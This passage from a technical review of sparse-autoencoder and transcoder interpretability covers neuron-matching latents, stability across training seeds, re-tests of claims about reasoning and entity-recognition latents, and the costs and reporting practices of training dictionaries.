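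Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both match the same neuron's, with cosine similarities above a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7. In most transcoders, these latents formed a distinct cluster, so the definition does not depend entirely on the cut-off. The matching neuron's activation also predicted whether the latent would fire, with a median score of at least 0.977 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

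They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoder sets for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows some of the results at a cut-off of 0.7.

| Model | Share of latents, second half of the model | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser set) | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 43% | 35% |
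| Qwen3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but they fire more than ten times as often as other latents, so they account for a large share of all activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski put that share at over half in late layers. Averaged over the second half of each model, the share is over half in seven of the 13 sets.

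They also revisited the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that track how many characters it has written on the current line, and uses them to determine when to start a new line. In Gemma 3 4B, they found similar latents by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at different widths. Of the eight clearest at layer 20, seven responded to the same positions in the line as a single neuron did. This replicates part of the Claude result on another model with another dictionary, and shows that much of it could have been found without a transcoder.

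### Which transcoder latents survive a new seed

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested stability by training pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed within each pair. They counted shared latents using nearly the same rule as Paulo and Belrose. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the counts in the other columns.

| Latents in the dictionary | Shared | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features that reappeared | Other latents that reappeared |
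|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

Transcoders are thus no more stable across seeds than the SAEs described earlier. The largest dictionary had about 30 times as many latents as the smallest but only about twice as many shared ones. Its 22,000 shared latents are close to the 20,480 units you get by counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once for positive activations and once for negative. Nearly half of the shared latents were neuron features, though these made up only about 1% of the dictionary.

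The other latents disagree partly because training hardly moved many of them from their random starting points, which differ between transcoders. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder vectors of non-neuron latents had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values. Neuron features had moved much further, and their median similarity was close to zero.

Longer training might therefore help. These transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, far fewer than Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, whose overlap grew with training. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest initializing the encoders with the neurons' directions, which produces many more neuron features. But two runs initialized this way would agree partly because they started from the same directions, as happened with the archetypal SAEs.

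The result also depends on the kind of transcoder. With 262,000 latents, the counts were as follows:

| Transcoder | Neuron features | Shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, trained with other code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU | 13,000 | 67,000 |

The JumpReLU transcoders shared at least 54,000 latents that were not neuron features, or more than a fifth of all such latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain these shared latents. They limit the claim that only neuron features reliably reappear, and they matter in practice because Google's transcoders for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use JumpReLU.

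### Which nodes of a graph should recur

In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder set except Llama 3.2 1B's, where the share was about 38%. In the first third, they made up at most 33%, and usually less after heavy pruning. On Gemma 3 4B, with 25 latents kept per token, the shares were 56% in late layers and 15% in early ones.

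These figures give a rough estimate of how much of a graph would survive retraining. Among the latents active on a typical token in the 256,000-latent TopK transcoders, about 81% of neuron features were shared between seeds, compared with about 6% of the others. If the nodes in a graph behave the same way, the expected share that would reappear in late layers is

0.56 × 0.81 + 0.44 × 0.06 ≈ 0.48

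and in early layers about 0.17. The estimate applies rates from one layer to the whole model, and the graphs came from JumpReLU transcoders, whose other latents are more stable. The true figures may therefore be higher. An edge needs a node at each end, so links between early and late layers would be less likely to reappear than the nodes themselves.

No one has yet made graphs for the same prompts using transcoders trained with two different seeds. Someone with a single downloaded transcoder can still check which latents in a graph match neurons in the model. Those latents probably don't depend on the training run. The others need to be checked with a second dictionary or in some other way, though a group of them might still represent the same information in both runs.

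Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the transcoder's match to the MLP's local behaviour comes mostly from its neuron features. They compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how each one's output responds to a tiny change in the input. In late layers, the cosine similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for everything else. This supports the view that the other latents help reconstruct the output without following the model's own steps. But the comparison covers only tiny changes, and larger interventions might give a different result.

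### What transcoders still do better than neurons

If the most reliable latents are copies of neurons, researchers could use the neurons instead of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the most active neurons at each layer and training a simple linear correction for what was lost. This model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model built from transcoders. They also found that neurons matched or beat transcoders at detecting concepts on all eight models they tested.

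Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output better than neurons did. In graphs that kept between 10 and 100 units per token, Google's transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons, but ordinary TopK transcoders did not.

Transcoders had the clearest advantage over neurons in detecting specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best detected it. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. For Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of phrases with Google's transcoder and for none with neurons. Neurons could still distinguish most phrases from similar text, but no single neuron was specific to any of them.

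The advantage also depends on the transcoder's training method. On Qwen3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once and 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder.

Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active at layer 22, each with several meanings. The transcoder had latents for "red" alone, each combining two to four neurons. This is a single example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts separately. Still, the example suggests that some latents without a matching neuron are useful, and that discarding all of them would lose information.

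### Do transcoders describe a model better than SAEs?

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers disagree about whether transcoders are more accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues compared how well each kind preserved the model's behaviour at a given sparsity on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs, and their advantage grew with model size. But Lieberum and colleagues, who tested six layers of Gemma 2 2B for Gemma Scope, found that transcoders did worse at every layer than SAEs trained on the MLP's output.

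Tuning may explain some of the conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged tuning their training recipe on transcoders, and Lieberum and colleagues listed this as a possible reason for the different results. The models and training recipes also differed. Training both kinds of dictionary on the same model, with equal tuning effort, would help resolve the disagreement.

SAEs can be expected to reconstruct more accurately than transcoders, because an SAE on the MLP's output receives the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute that vector from the MLP's input. This harder task gives transcoders the fixed connections between latents that make circuit tracing easier. Shi and colleagues caution that these connections belong to the transcoder and describe the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates its MLP well.

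## How have published claims about single features fared when re-tested?

Re-tests have usually confirmed that latents respond to the kind of text the original studies described. Claims about what the latents mean, or what people can use them for, have done less well. When a result changed, the cause was often unclear because several parts of the experiment had changed at once.

### Latents for reasoning

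In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents behind the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. They trained a ReLU SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19, using equal amounts of chat logs and reasoning traces.

To find candidates, they chose ten words that are much more common in reasoning traces than in finished solutions and that signal doubt, reflection or a change of approach. They then gave each latent a score:

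ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

Each share is the latent's average activation divided by the total for all latents. "Near" means at most two tokens before or three tokens after one of the words. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words. Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 latents with the highest scores and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

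Steering seemed to support this. Amplifying latent 61,104 raised the score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics test, from 53.3% to 66.7%. The gain was only four problems, and the latent came from a group picked for good results. In a preliminary test on another set of mathematics problems, nine of the 46 latents improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, while eight lowered it by two to four points.

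Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the 46 latents existed before the model learned to reason. They trained an SAE on the base Llama model, continued training it in stages, and counted a latent as present if the new SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 was present at first, and 4% were present after training on reasoning traces with the base model. The share rose to between 51% and 60% when they used both the reasoning model and reasoning traces. A latent that only detects a word such as "wait" could also appear in a base model's dictionary, so these results are some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the latents just detect such words. But Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that learning to reason may have rotated the directions. At least 40% of the latents were also still missing from an SAE for the same reasoning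 model, trained partly on the same kind of text.

### Testing whether the latents detect phrasing

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that many such latents detect the phrases that accompany reasoning. They required a genuine reasoning feature to fire on reasoning, stay silent on other text that contains similar phrases, and keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning. Their procedure has three steps:

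1. Find candidates. For each latent, compare its highest activation in passages of reasoning with its highest activation in passages of ordinary text. Rank latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and keep the top 100.
2. Insert tokens. Find the tokens that activate each latent most strongly and insert a few of them, typically three, into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. Try eight ways of doing this and record the largest rise in average activation.
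3. Search for counterexamples. If the rise is less than 0.2 standard deviations, ask Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the latent detects. The model then writes non-reasoning passages meant to activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning meant to silence it.

In the 14 main configurations, which combine different models, layers and reasoning datasets, inserting tokens raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates. Across all 22 configurations, including those in the appendices, the range was 43% to 96%. These figures include small effects of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. If only effects of at least 0.5 are counted, the range is 29% to 75% in the main configurations and 8% to 20% for the two Gemma 2 models. Inserted tokens therefore explain many candidates well, but not most of those in Gemma 2.

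Ma and colleagues applied the third step to 248 of the remaining latents from the main configurations, and none met their definition. For example, latent 1,123 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fired on a first-person account of stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly", but not on a plain explanation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven.

The candidates also depended heavily on the text used to find them. A latent for reasoning in general should be among the top 100 for both a set of mathematics problems and a set of general questions. On the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 latents, even with the same model and dictionary.

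Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour phrases. Suppose that an activation during reasoning is the sum of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the content:

h = a v_1 + b g

The cue always points along v_1, while g is spread randomly over many other directions. Let a and b both be 1, and let g cover 100 perpendicular directions, with a typical size of 0.1 along each. If the L1 penalty reduces every activation by 0.25 and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps an activation of 0.75, but only about 0.2% of the content's squared length remains. This happens even if the dictionary contains all the right directions. An SAE could therefore lose reasoning and keep the cue, but this calculation doesn't show whether real models represent reasoning this way.

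The third step is a very hard test, and the results depend on what counts as reasoning. A latent for uncertainty should stop activating if a paraphrase removes the hesitation. Someone writing a plan for packing china is arguably reasoning, although Ma and colleagues count such a passage as non-reasoning text. It would help to run the same search on latents with uncontroversial meanings, such as those for a particular language. If those also failed, failure would be little evidence of a problem specific to reasoning latents.

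### Did the re-test cover the original latents?

Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' own SAE at layer 19 in one configuration, so a difference in dictionaries can't explain the disagreement there. Inserted tokens activated 77% of the candidate features from the mathematics dataset and 59% of those from the general one.

However, these candidates were not the original 46 latents. Ma and colleagues selected theirs by comparing reasoning with ordinary web text, which favours latents that are active throughout a mathematical solution. Galichin and colleagues compared different positions within reasoning traces, which favours latents that fire around a few words. The two lists may overlap, but the percentages do not measure how the original latents would do.

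They might well do worse, because ReasonScore selects latents for being active near particular words. Galichin and colleagues give the numbers of several latents, including 61,104 and the "reflection" latents 4,395 and 46,691, so anyone with the SAE can test the original claim directly by inserting the ten words into ordinary text and measuring these latents.

The steering results also seem to conflict, but they are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues amplified three latents in Gemma 3 12B, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues. None improved the model's accuracy. One reduced its score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and ways of choosing latents. Galichin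 and colleagues also reported the best of many latents, while Ma and colleagues tested only three.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked how a model tells whether it knows about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using Gemma Scope, they gave each latent a separation score:

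s = (fraction of known entities on which it fires) − (fraction of unknown entities on which it fires)

They reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown entities. To find general latents, they compared each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latent with the highest. The best latents were in the middle layers, and scores levelled off after about layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

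Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model with the latent for unknown entities, and it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions, including one about a famous basketball player. They also steered with random latents as a control. The intervention was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. But refusals also fell sharply when they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction.

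Repeating the study on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope produced the same pattern with weaker effects. The effects were also weaker on Gemma 2 9B, where the dictionary came from the same release as the original study's dictionary, so Llama Scope may not be the cause of the weaker result on Llama.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) is a more distant replication that used a newly trained TopK SAE on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best single latent distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, meaning it would correctly rank a random pair of one known and one unknown entity 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the full activations, reached an AUROC of 0.887.

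Vicentino calls the two results statistically indistinguishable because their 95% intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 and 0.823 to 0.941). Overlap is weak evidence that two methods are equally good, especially if both were scored on the same examples, because comparing them example by example would then be more sensitive. Still, the latent clearly carries information about whether the model knows an entity.

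| Finding on Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope | Qwen3.6-27B with a new SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Some latents separate known from unknown entities | Replicated | Replicated |
| The signal is strongest in the middle layers | Replicated | Replicated |
| Steering one latent changes how often the model refuses | Replicated, with a weaker effect | No effect on refusal calibration |

The last result does not straightforwardly contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who measured whether steering changed the number of refusals. Vicentino measured calibration, meaning whether the model refuses when it lacks the answer and answers when it has it. Steering that makes a model refuse everything would succeed in the first test and fail in the second.

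Vicentino also ablated 200 latents at once, and the effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of 200. But when a Claude model checked the answers, the ablation had made the tested model invent more. Wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. Comparison with a random control can show only that the choice of latents matters, not whether the effect is the desired one. The starting figure of 8% is also surprisingly low for entities the model is supposed to know, so this test had little room to detect any loss of knowledge.

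Changing only the dictionary would be more informative, and one informal experiment tried this. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested the original model with Gemma Scope's transcoders instead of its SAEs. It found 106 latents that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented people. Ablating them reduced the probability of the correct answer by 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for 535 random latents. The author concluded that the 106 latents were not specific to recognising entities.

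But the control group was five times larger. Per latent, the drop was about 0.017% for the shared latents and 0.013% for the random ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the shared latents matter less. The post also measured whether the base model recalled a fact, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' main result was about refusals in the chat model. A better test would use the original questions and compare the shared latents with random groups of 106 latents that have similar activations.

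### A text-analysis toolkit on smaller dictionaries

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used latents to analyse collections of documents. They fed each document to a model and recorded the highest activation of every latent, which turned the document into a long list of labelled numbers. They used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and later repeated the main checks with 16,000-latent and 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

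| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, 65K latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65K latents | Gemma 2 2B, 16K latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how two sets of documents differ | Labels close to the known differences | Some differences recovered | Worse than 65K |
| Find planted correlations | Recovered | Some recovered, with much more noise | None recovered |
| Group documents by topic, style or other properties | Worked | Worked, but quality varied by property | Same |

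For the second task, Jiang and colleagues added ten generated documents to 990 ordinary ones. The generated documents combined unrelated properties, such as Croatian text with many emojis, or the rules of baseball with slang. The method looks for pairs of latents that often fire on the same documents but have dissimilar labels. It measures how often they fire together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

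NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the fraction of documents on which latent i fires, and p(i, j) is the fraction on which latents i and j both fire. The result is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together.

Jiang and colleagues think the 16K dictionary probably failed because it often lacked the relevant latents. They note, for example, that none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". This is a reasonable guess, but a missing label does not prove that a latent is missing. A latent that fires on Croatian might have a broader label, such as "text in foreign languages", or a wrong one.

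A broad latent could also hide the correlation. Suppose that ten of 1,000 documents are in Croatian and contain emojis, and that an emoji latent fires on those ten and ten others. If a Croatian latent fires only on the ten, the NPMI is 0.85. If the dictionary instead has one latent for all foreign languages, which fires on the ten and 90 others, the NPMI falls to 0.35. Jiang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.6 on real data, so they would find the first pair and miss the second. Small dictionaries tend to have broader latents, so a search with the 16K dictionary could miss the correlation even if the dictionary does respond to Croatian.

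The explanation also has to cover the other planted correlations. Baseball is a common subject in English text, so it would be surprising if the dictionary had no latent for it. Running the planted documents through the SAE would show which latents fire on them, whatever their labels. If a latent fires on Croatian alone, the problem is its label or the later filtering. If only broad latents fire, the dictionary is too coarse for this method. If no latents distinguish the planted documents, Jiang and colleagues are right.

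Their results show that width matters. Of the two dictionaries for the same Gemma model, only the wider one recovered any correlations. Width had a larger effect than model size when Jiang and colleagues tested retrieval (finding documents with a given property) on several Gemma dictionaries.

The wider Gemma dictionary and the Llama one both have about 65,000 latents, so width can't explain why the Gemma one did worse. Jiang and colleagues list the Gemma model's family, size and lack of instruction tuning as differences. The training text, the type of SAE and the source of the labels also differed. In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared Goodfire's SAEs for the 8B and 70B Llama models, which they believe share a recipe. The larger model's labels were more accurate on chat responses but about equally accurate on scientific abstracts and general text, which makes model size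 alone a less likely cause.

### What to blame when a result changes

Researchers have explained these differences in several ways.

| Re-test | Model | Dictionary | Test | How the researchers explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, on the original reasoning SAE | Same | Same | Different | The latents detect phrasing, so the original interpretation is wrong |
| Ferrando and colleagues, on Llama | Different | Different | Same | The mechanism is similar but weaker in this model |
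| Vicentino | Different | Different | Partly different | The signal is real but does not help to correct hallucinations |
| *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* | Same | Different | Different | Recognition is spread over many latents, or the transcoders fail to isolate it |
| Jiang and colleagues, with 16K latents | Different | Different | Same | The dictionary lacks the relevant latents |

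Most of these explanations are plausible, but few of the experiments can rule out the alternatives. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call the general problem underdetermination because several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause. They ask for interpretations that predict the effect of an intervention, with the criteria for failure set in advance. They also cite a refusal feature found on chat text that did not carry over to web text, even though the model stayed the same.

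If the model and the dictionary both change, the experiment measures only their combined effect. Researchers can't move a dictionary to another model to separate the two, because its vectors describe the activations of the model it was trained on. They can apply the same training recipe to both models, which gives four combinations. For entity recognition, two of them have results:

| | Gemma Scope's recipe | Vicentino's recipe |
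|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Steering one latent causes refusals | To be tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B | To be tested | Steering one latent has no effect on calibration |

The top-right combination would take less compute to add, because Gemma 2 2B is much smaller. If steering a latent from the new dictionary also caused refusals, the recipe would be an unlikely explanation for the result on Qwen; otherwise, it would be the most likely one. Each combination needs dictionaries from several seeds, and all four need the same questions and the same measure, which should count refusals separately for known and unknown entities.

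Researchers could run a quicker check without a dictionary by steering Qwen, at a range of strengths, along the difference between its average activations for known and unknown entities. Vicentino already computed this difference and used it as a classifier, with an AUROC of 0.859. If steering changed refusals, the model would have a usable direction that the SAE's best latent had missed. If it didn't, the more likely explanation would be that Qwen represents the distinction without that affecting when it refuses.

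The most useful comparison for the toolkit would use a 65K SAE for Gemma 2 2B with the same SAE type, training chat logs and labelling model as Goodfire's. If it did as well as the Llama SAE, the training recipe or the labels would explain the gap. If it did as badly as Gemma Scope, the gap would probably be due to the models.

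## When should a group train its own dictionary, and what should it report?

A group needs its own dictionary when no public one covers the model, layer or kind of text it wants to study. It also has good reason to train one when its conclusion depends on a few latents and there is no second dictionary to check them against. Otherwise, using a public dictionary and adding a check that doesn't rely on any dictionary is usually a better use of a small budget.

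### What training costs

Few groups would have the compute and storage to train a full suite. For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Gemma Scope 2 was larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

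Training a single dictionary takes far less compute than training the full release. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131,000-latent SAE in 45 milliseconds. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so the training steps take about 24 hours. With 500 million tokens, they would take an hour and a half. The full release contains more than 2,000 SAEs. Many are narrower and faster to train, but 2,000 runs of 24 hours would occupy the same eight chips for more than five years.

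Training an SAE also requires running the language model to produce activations. Running a network takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes roughly six. An SAE of this width for Gemma 2 9B has about 0.94 billion weights, so training it takes about 5.6 billion operations per token. Running the first half of the language model takes about 9 billion more. Saving the activations lets several training runs share them, and Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

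Storage can then become the obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that 1 billion tokens of activations from all layers of a 1B Llama model take more than 130 terabytes. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation vector, and a transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP. At two bytes per number, that gives

10⁹ tokens × 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 terabytes

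One layer would take about 8 terabytes. A group can avoid storing that much by keeping a buffer of a million or more tokens and refilling it during training. This shuffles the data less thoroughly, but Lindsey and colleagues found that even training without any shuffling had little effect on the final result, although it made training less stable.

Groups can train per-layer transcoders one layer at a time, but they have to train all the layers of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) together. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training CLTs. They trained one for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about $400.

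The CLT has 65,536 latents at each of the 16 layers. It needs 16 encoder matrices and, because each layer writes to itself and every later one, 136 decoder matrices. That makes about 20 billion weights, compared with little more than 1 billion in the language model itself. To handle this size, the library divides the latents among the GPUs and compresses the stored activations from 20 terabytes to about 4. Part of the compression is rounding the activations to eight bits, which introduces an error of 12.5%.

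Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 for their CLTs, similar to earlier implementations. They evaluate accuracy and speed, but not how many of the latents would reappear if the CLTs were retrained with a new seed.

### What a short training run gives up

A group with little compute might stop training when the loss levels off. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 32 H200 GPUs, and the loss leveled off after about 4,000 steps. If the batch size of 4,096 counts tokens, that is only about 16 million tokens.

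The features are probably far from settled at that point. Ghosh and colleagues found that even after 50 million tokens, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had only 29% of the features of one trained on 500 million. They recommend choosing the amount of data to suit the goal. A short run may be enough for a study of average scores, but claims about individual features need an explicit reproducibility check.

To choose activations for a small run, Ghosh and colleagues also compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. The second method gave higher label scores in 79% of comparisons, but its SAEs preserved the model's predictions less well. A group that chose its training data by label score would therefore tend to get a less accurate dictionary.

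### Comparing the options

| Option | Extra cost | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dictionary alone | Almost none | Whether the result follows from the published files | Whether any other dictionary would give the same result |
| Second public dictionary for the same model | Analysis only | Whether the result survives a different recipe or seed | Which difference caused a failure |
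| One layer retrained with a new seed | One training run | Whether the result depends on a single run | How often each latent reappears |
| Several seeds | One training run each | How stable each latent is | Errors that come from the recipe |
| Probe, neurons or behavioural test | Usually small | Whether the finding holds without a dictionary | Whether a latent is the right unit of explanation |

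The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 are the easiest second dictionaries to use for questions about the four layers they cover. Other pairs of public dictionaries need more care. For example, Llama Scope and Goodfire's smaller SAE both cover layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, but Goodfire trained its SAE on the instruction-tuned version. If a latent appears in only one of them, the cause could be the dictionary or the model.

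How many seeds to train depends on the claim. Suppose a latent reappears in a fraction p of all training runs:

| p | Chance of a match in one new run | Chance of a match in all of three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.01% |

One new run exposes most of the very unstable latents, but it will miss a latent that reappears only half the time in about half of cases. Three runs expose most of those too. With many more runs, a group can estimate p, the probability that a latent reappears, for each latent and combine the most stable ones into a new dictionary, as the 96-SAE study did.

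A check without a dictionary is often quicker. A probe shows whether the activations contain a given piece of information, though not whether the model uses it. A behavioural test can check a prediction directly, as with the parity latent in GPT-2.

For transcoders, a user can also compare a latent's vectors with the model's neurons using only the two sets of weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and keeping only the strongest 64 or so at each layer. They also advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the layer has neurons.

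In practice, this second piece of advice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons but use only some of them on each token. These models' neurons may also be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron's strongest example contained the target two-word phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost no cases in Gemma 3 4B.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons should be the main object of study and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share that were to 99% or more without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, many groups will not need a dictionary. However,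 transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons in detecting specific phrases, which is evidence against giving up dictionaries yet.

### Predicting stability from a single run

The compute needed to test a latent's stability goes mainly to training dictionaries with extra seeds. The predictor from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this training by using six statistics from a single dictionary. The table shows how well each statistic distinguished stable from unstable features in SAEs for Pythia 70M. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

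| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same dictionary | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution: how much the error rises when the latent is set to zero | 0.802 |
| Average activation when the latent fires | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

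A latent's firing frequency predicts only slightly better than chance whether it will reappear in other runs. The combined predictor does much better, but its test left out latents that reappeared in some of the other runs but not all. On Pythia 160M, these made up roughly one in six of the latents that fired often enough to measure. They are the hardest to classify, so the predictor would probably do worse on a complete dictionary.

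With an AUROC of 0.869, the predictor would classify about 79% of each group correctly, not 87%, if the scores of stable and unstable features followed bell curves of equal width and the cut-off were halfway between them. In the Pythia 70M data, 76% of the labelled features were stable, so 92% of the features marked stable would actually be stable. In a dictionary where only 30% of features are stable, that figure would fall to 61%.

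The predictor transferred well to larger Pythia models. On Pythia 410M it scored 0.819, compared with 0.831 for a predictor fitted to that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than chance, but rescaling each statistic using GPT-2's own average and spread raised the score to 0.772. Training length also affects transfer. A predictor fitted to SAEs after 50 million tokens of training scored only 0.697 on SAEs trained on 1 billion.

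Anyone can compute the six statistics for a public dictionary. Crowding, encoder length and bias come from the weights, and the other three require running the model on a sample of text, which was 1.3 million tokens in the study. Finding out whether the predictor still works is harder, because the study covered only TopK SAEs at one layer of each model, while Google's releases use JumpReLU.

The encoder bias in a public file may also differ from the one learned in training. For example, Lieberum and colleagues folded the decoder bias into the encoder bias after training so that users would not have to subtract it themselves. This matters little for the predictor, since leaving out the encoder bias lowered its AUROC by only 0.004.

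The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 would allow a proper test of the predictor. A user should first confirm, with the index check described earlier, that the seeds have different starting weights. The user could then match latents across seeds at one layer to label each as stable or unstable, fit the predictor to those labels, and test it at the other three layers. If it worked there, it could rank latents at layers where Google published only one seed. The result would apply to one width and sparsity, so dictionaries in the release with other widths or sparsities would need their own test.

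### What a private dictionary costs other researchers

A newly trained dictionary is valuable as a second source of evidence because it doesn't share the accidents of a public release's training run. But if the group keeps it private, other researchers cannot inspect its latents, try them on new text or repeat an intervention. They also cannot check whether its latents match those in their own dictionary, because that requires both sets of vectors. Publishing the full training recipe doesn't solve this, since a new run may not produce the latents the study used.

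Access to the weights is what let Ma and colleagues re-test claims about reasoning latents on the original SAE.

Publishing a dictionary takes few resources compared with training it. Even the 20-billion-weight CLT would take up only about 41 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A group can make its dictionary more useful to others by matching the layer, site and width of a public release where possible, and by reporting its main result with both dictionaries.

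### What to report

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Release, exact file and file version | A release may contain several dictionaries for one layer, and its owners may later replace a file |
| Layer and site | Releases count layers differently, and the same latent number exists in many dictionaries |
| Latent numbers | Several latents may have similar labels, and another labelling model will word them differently |
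| Loading code | The wrong scaling, activation function or text length can make a good dictionary look bad |
| How the group checked the labels, and when it downloaded them | A label may fail on other kinds of text, and websites can change it |
| Seeds tried, including failures | One success means less if the group tried ten seeds, and a "new seed" may change only the data order |
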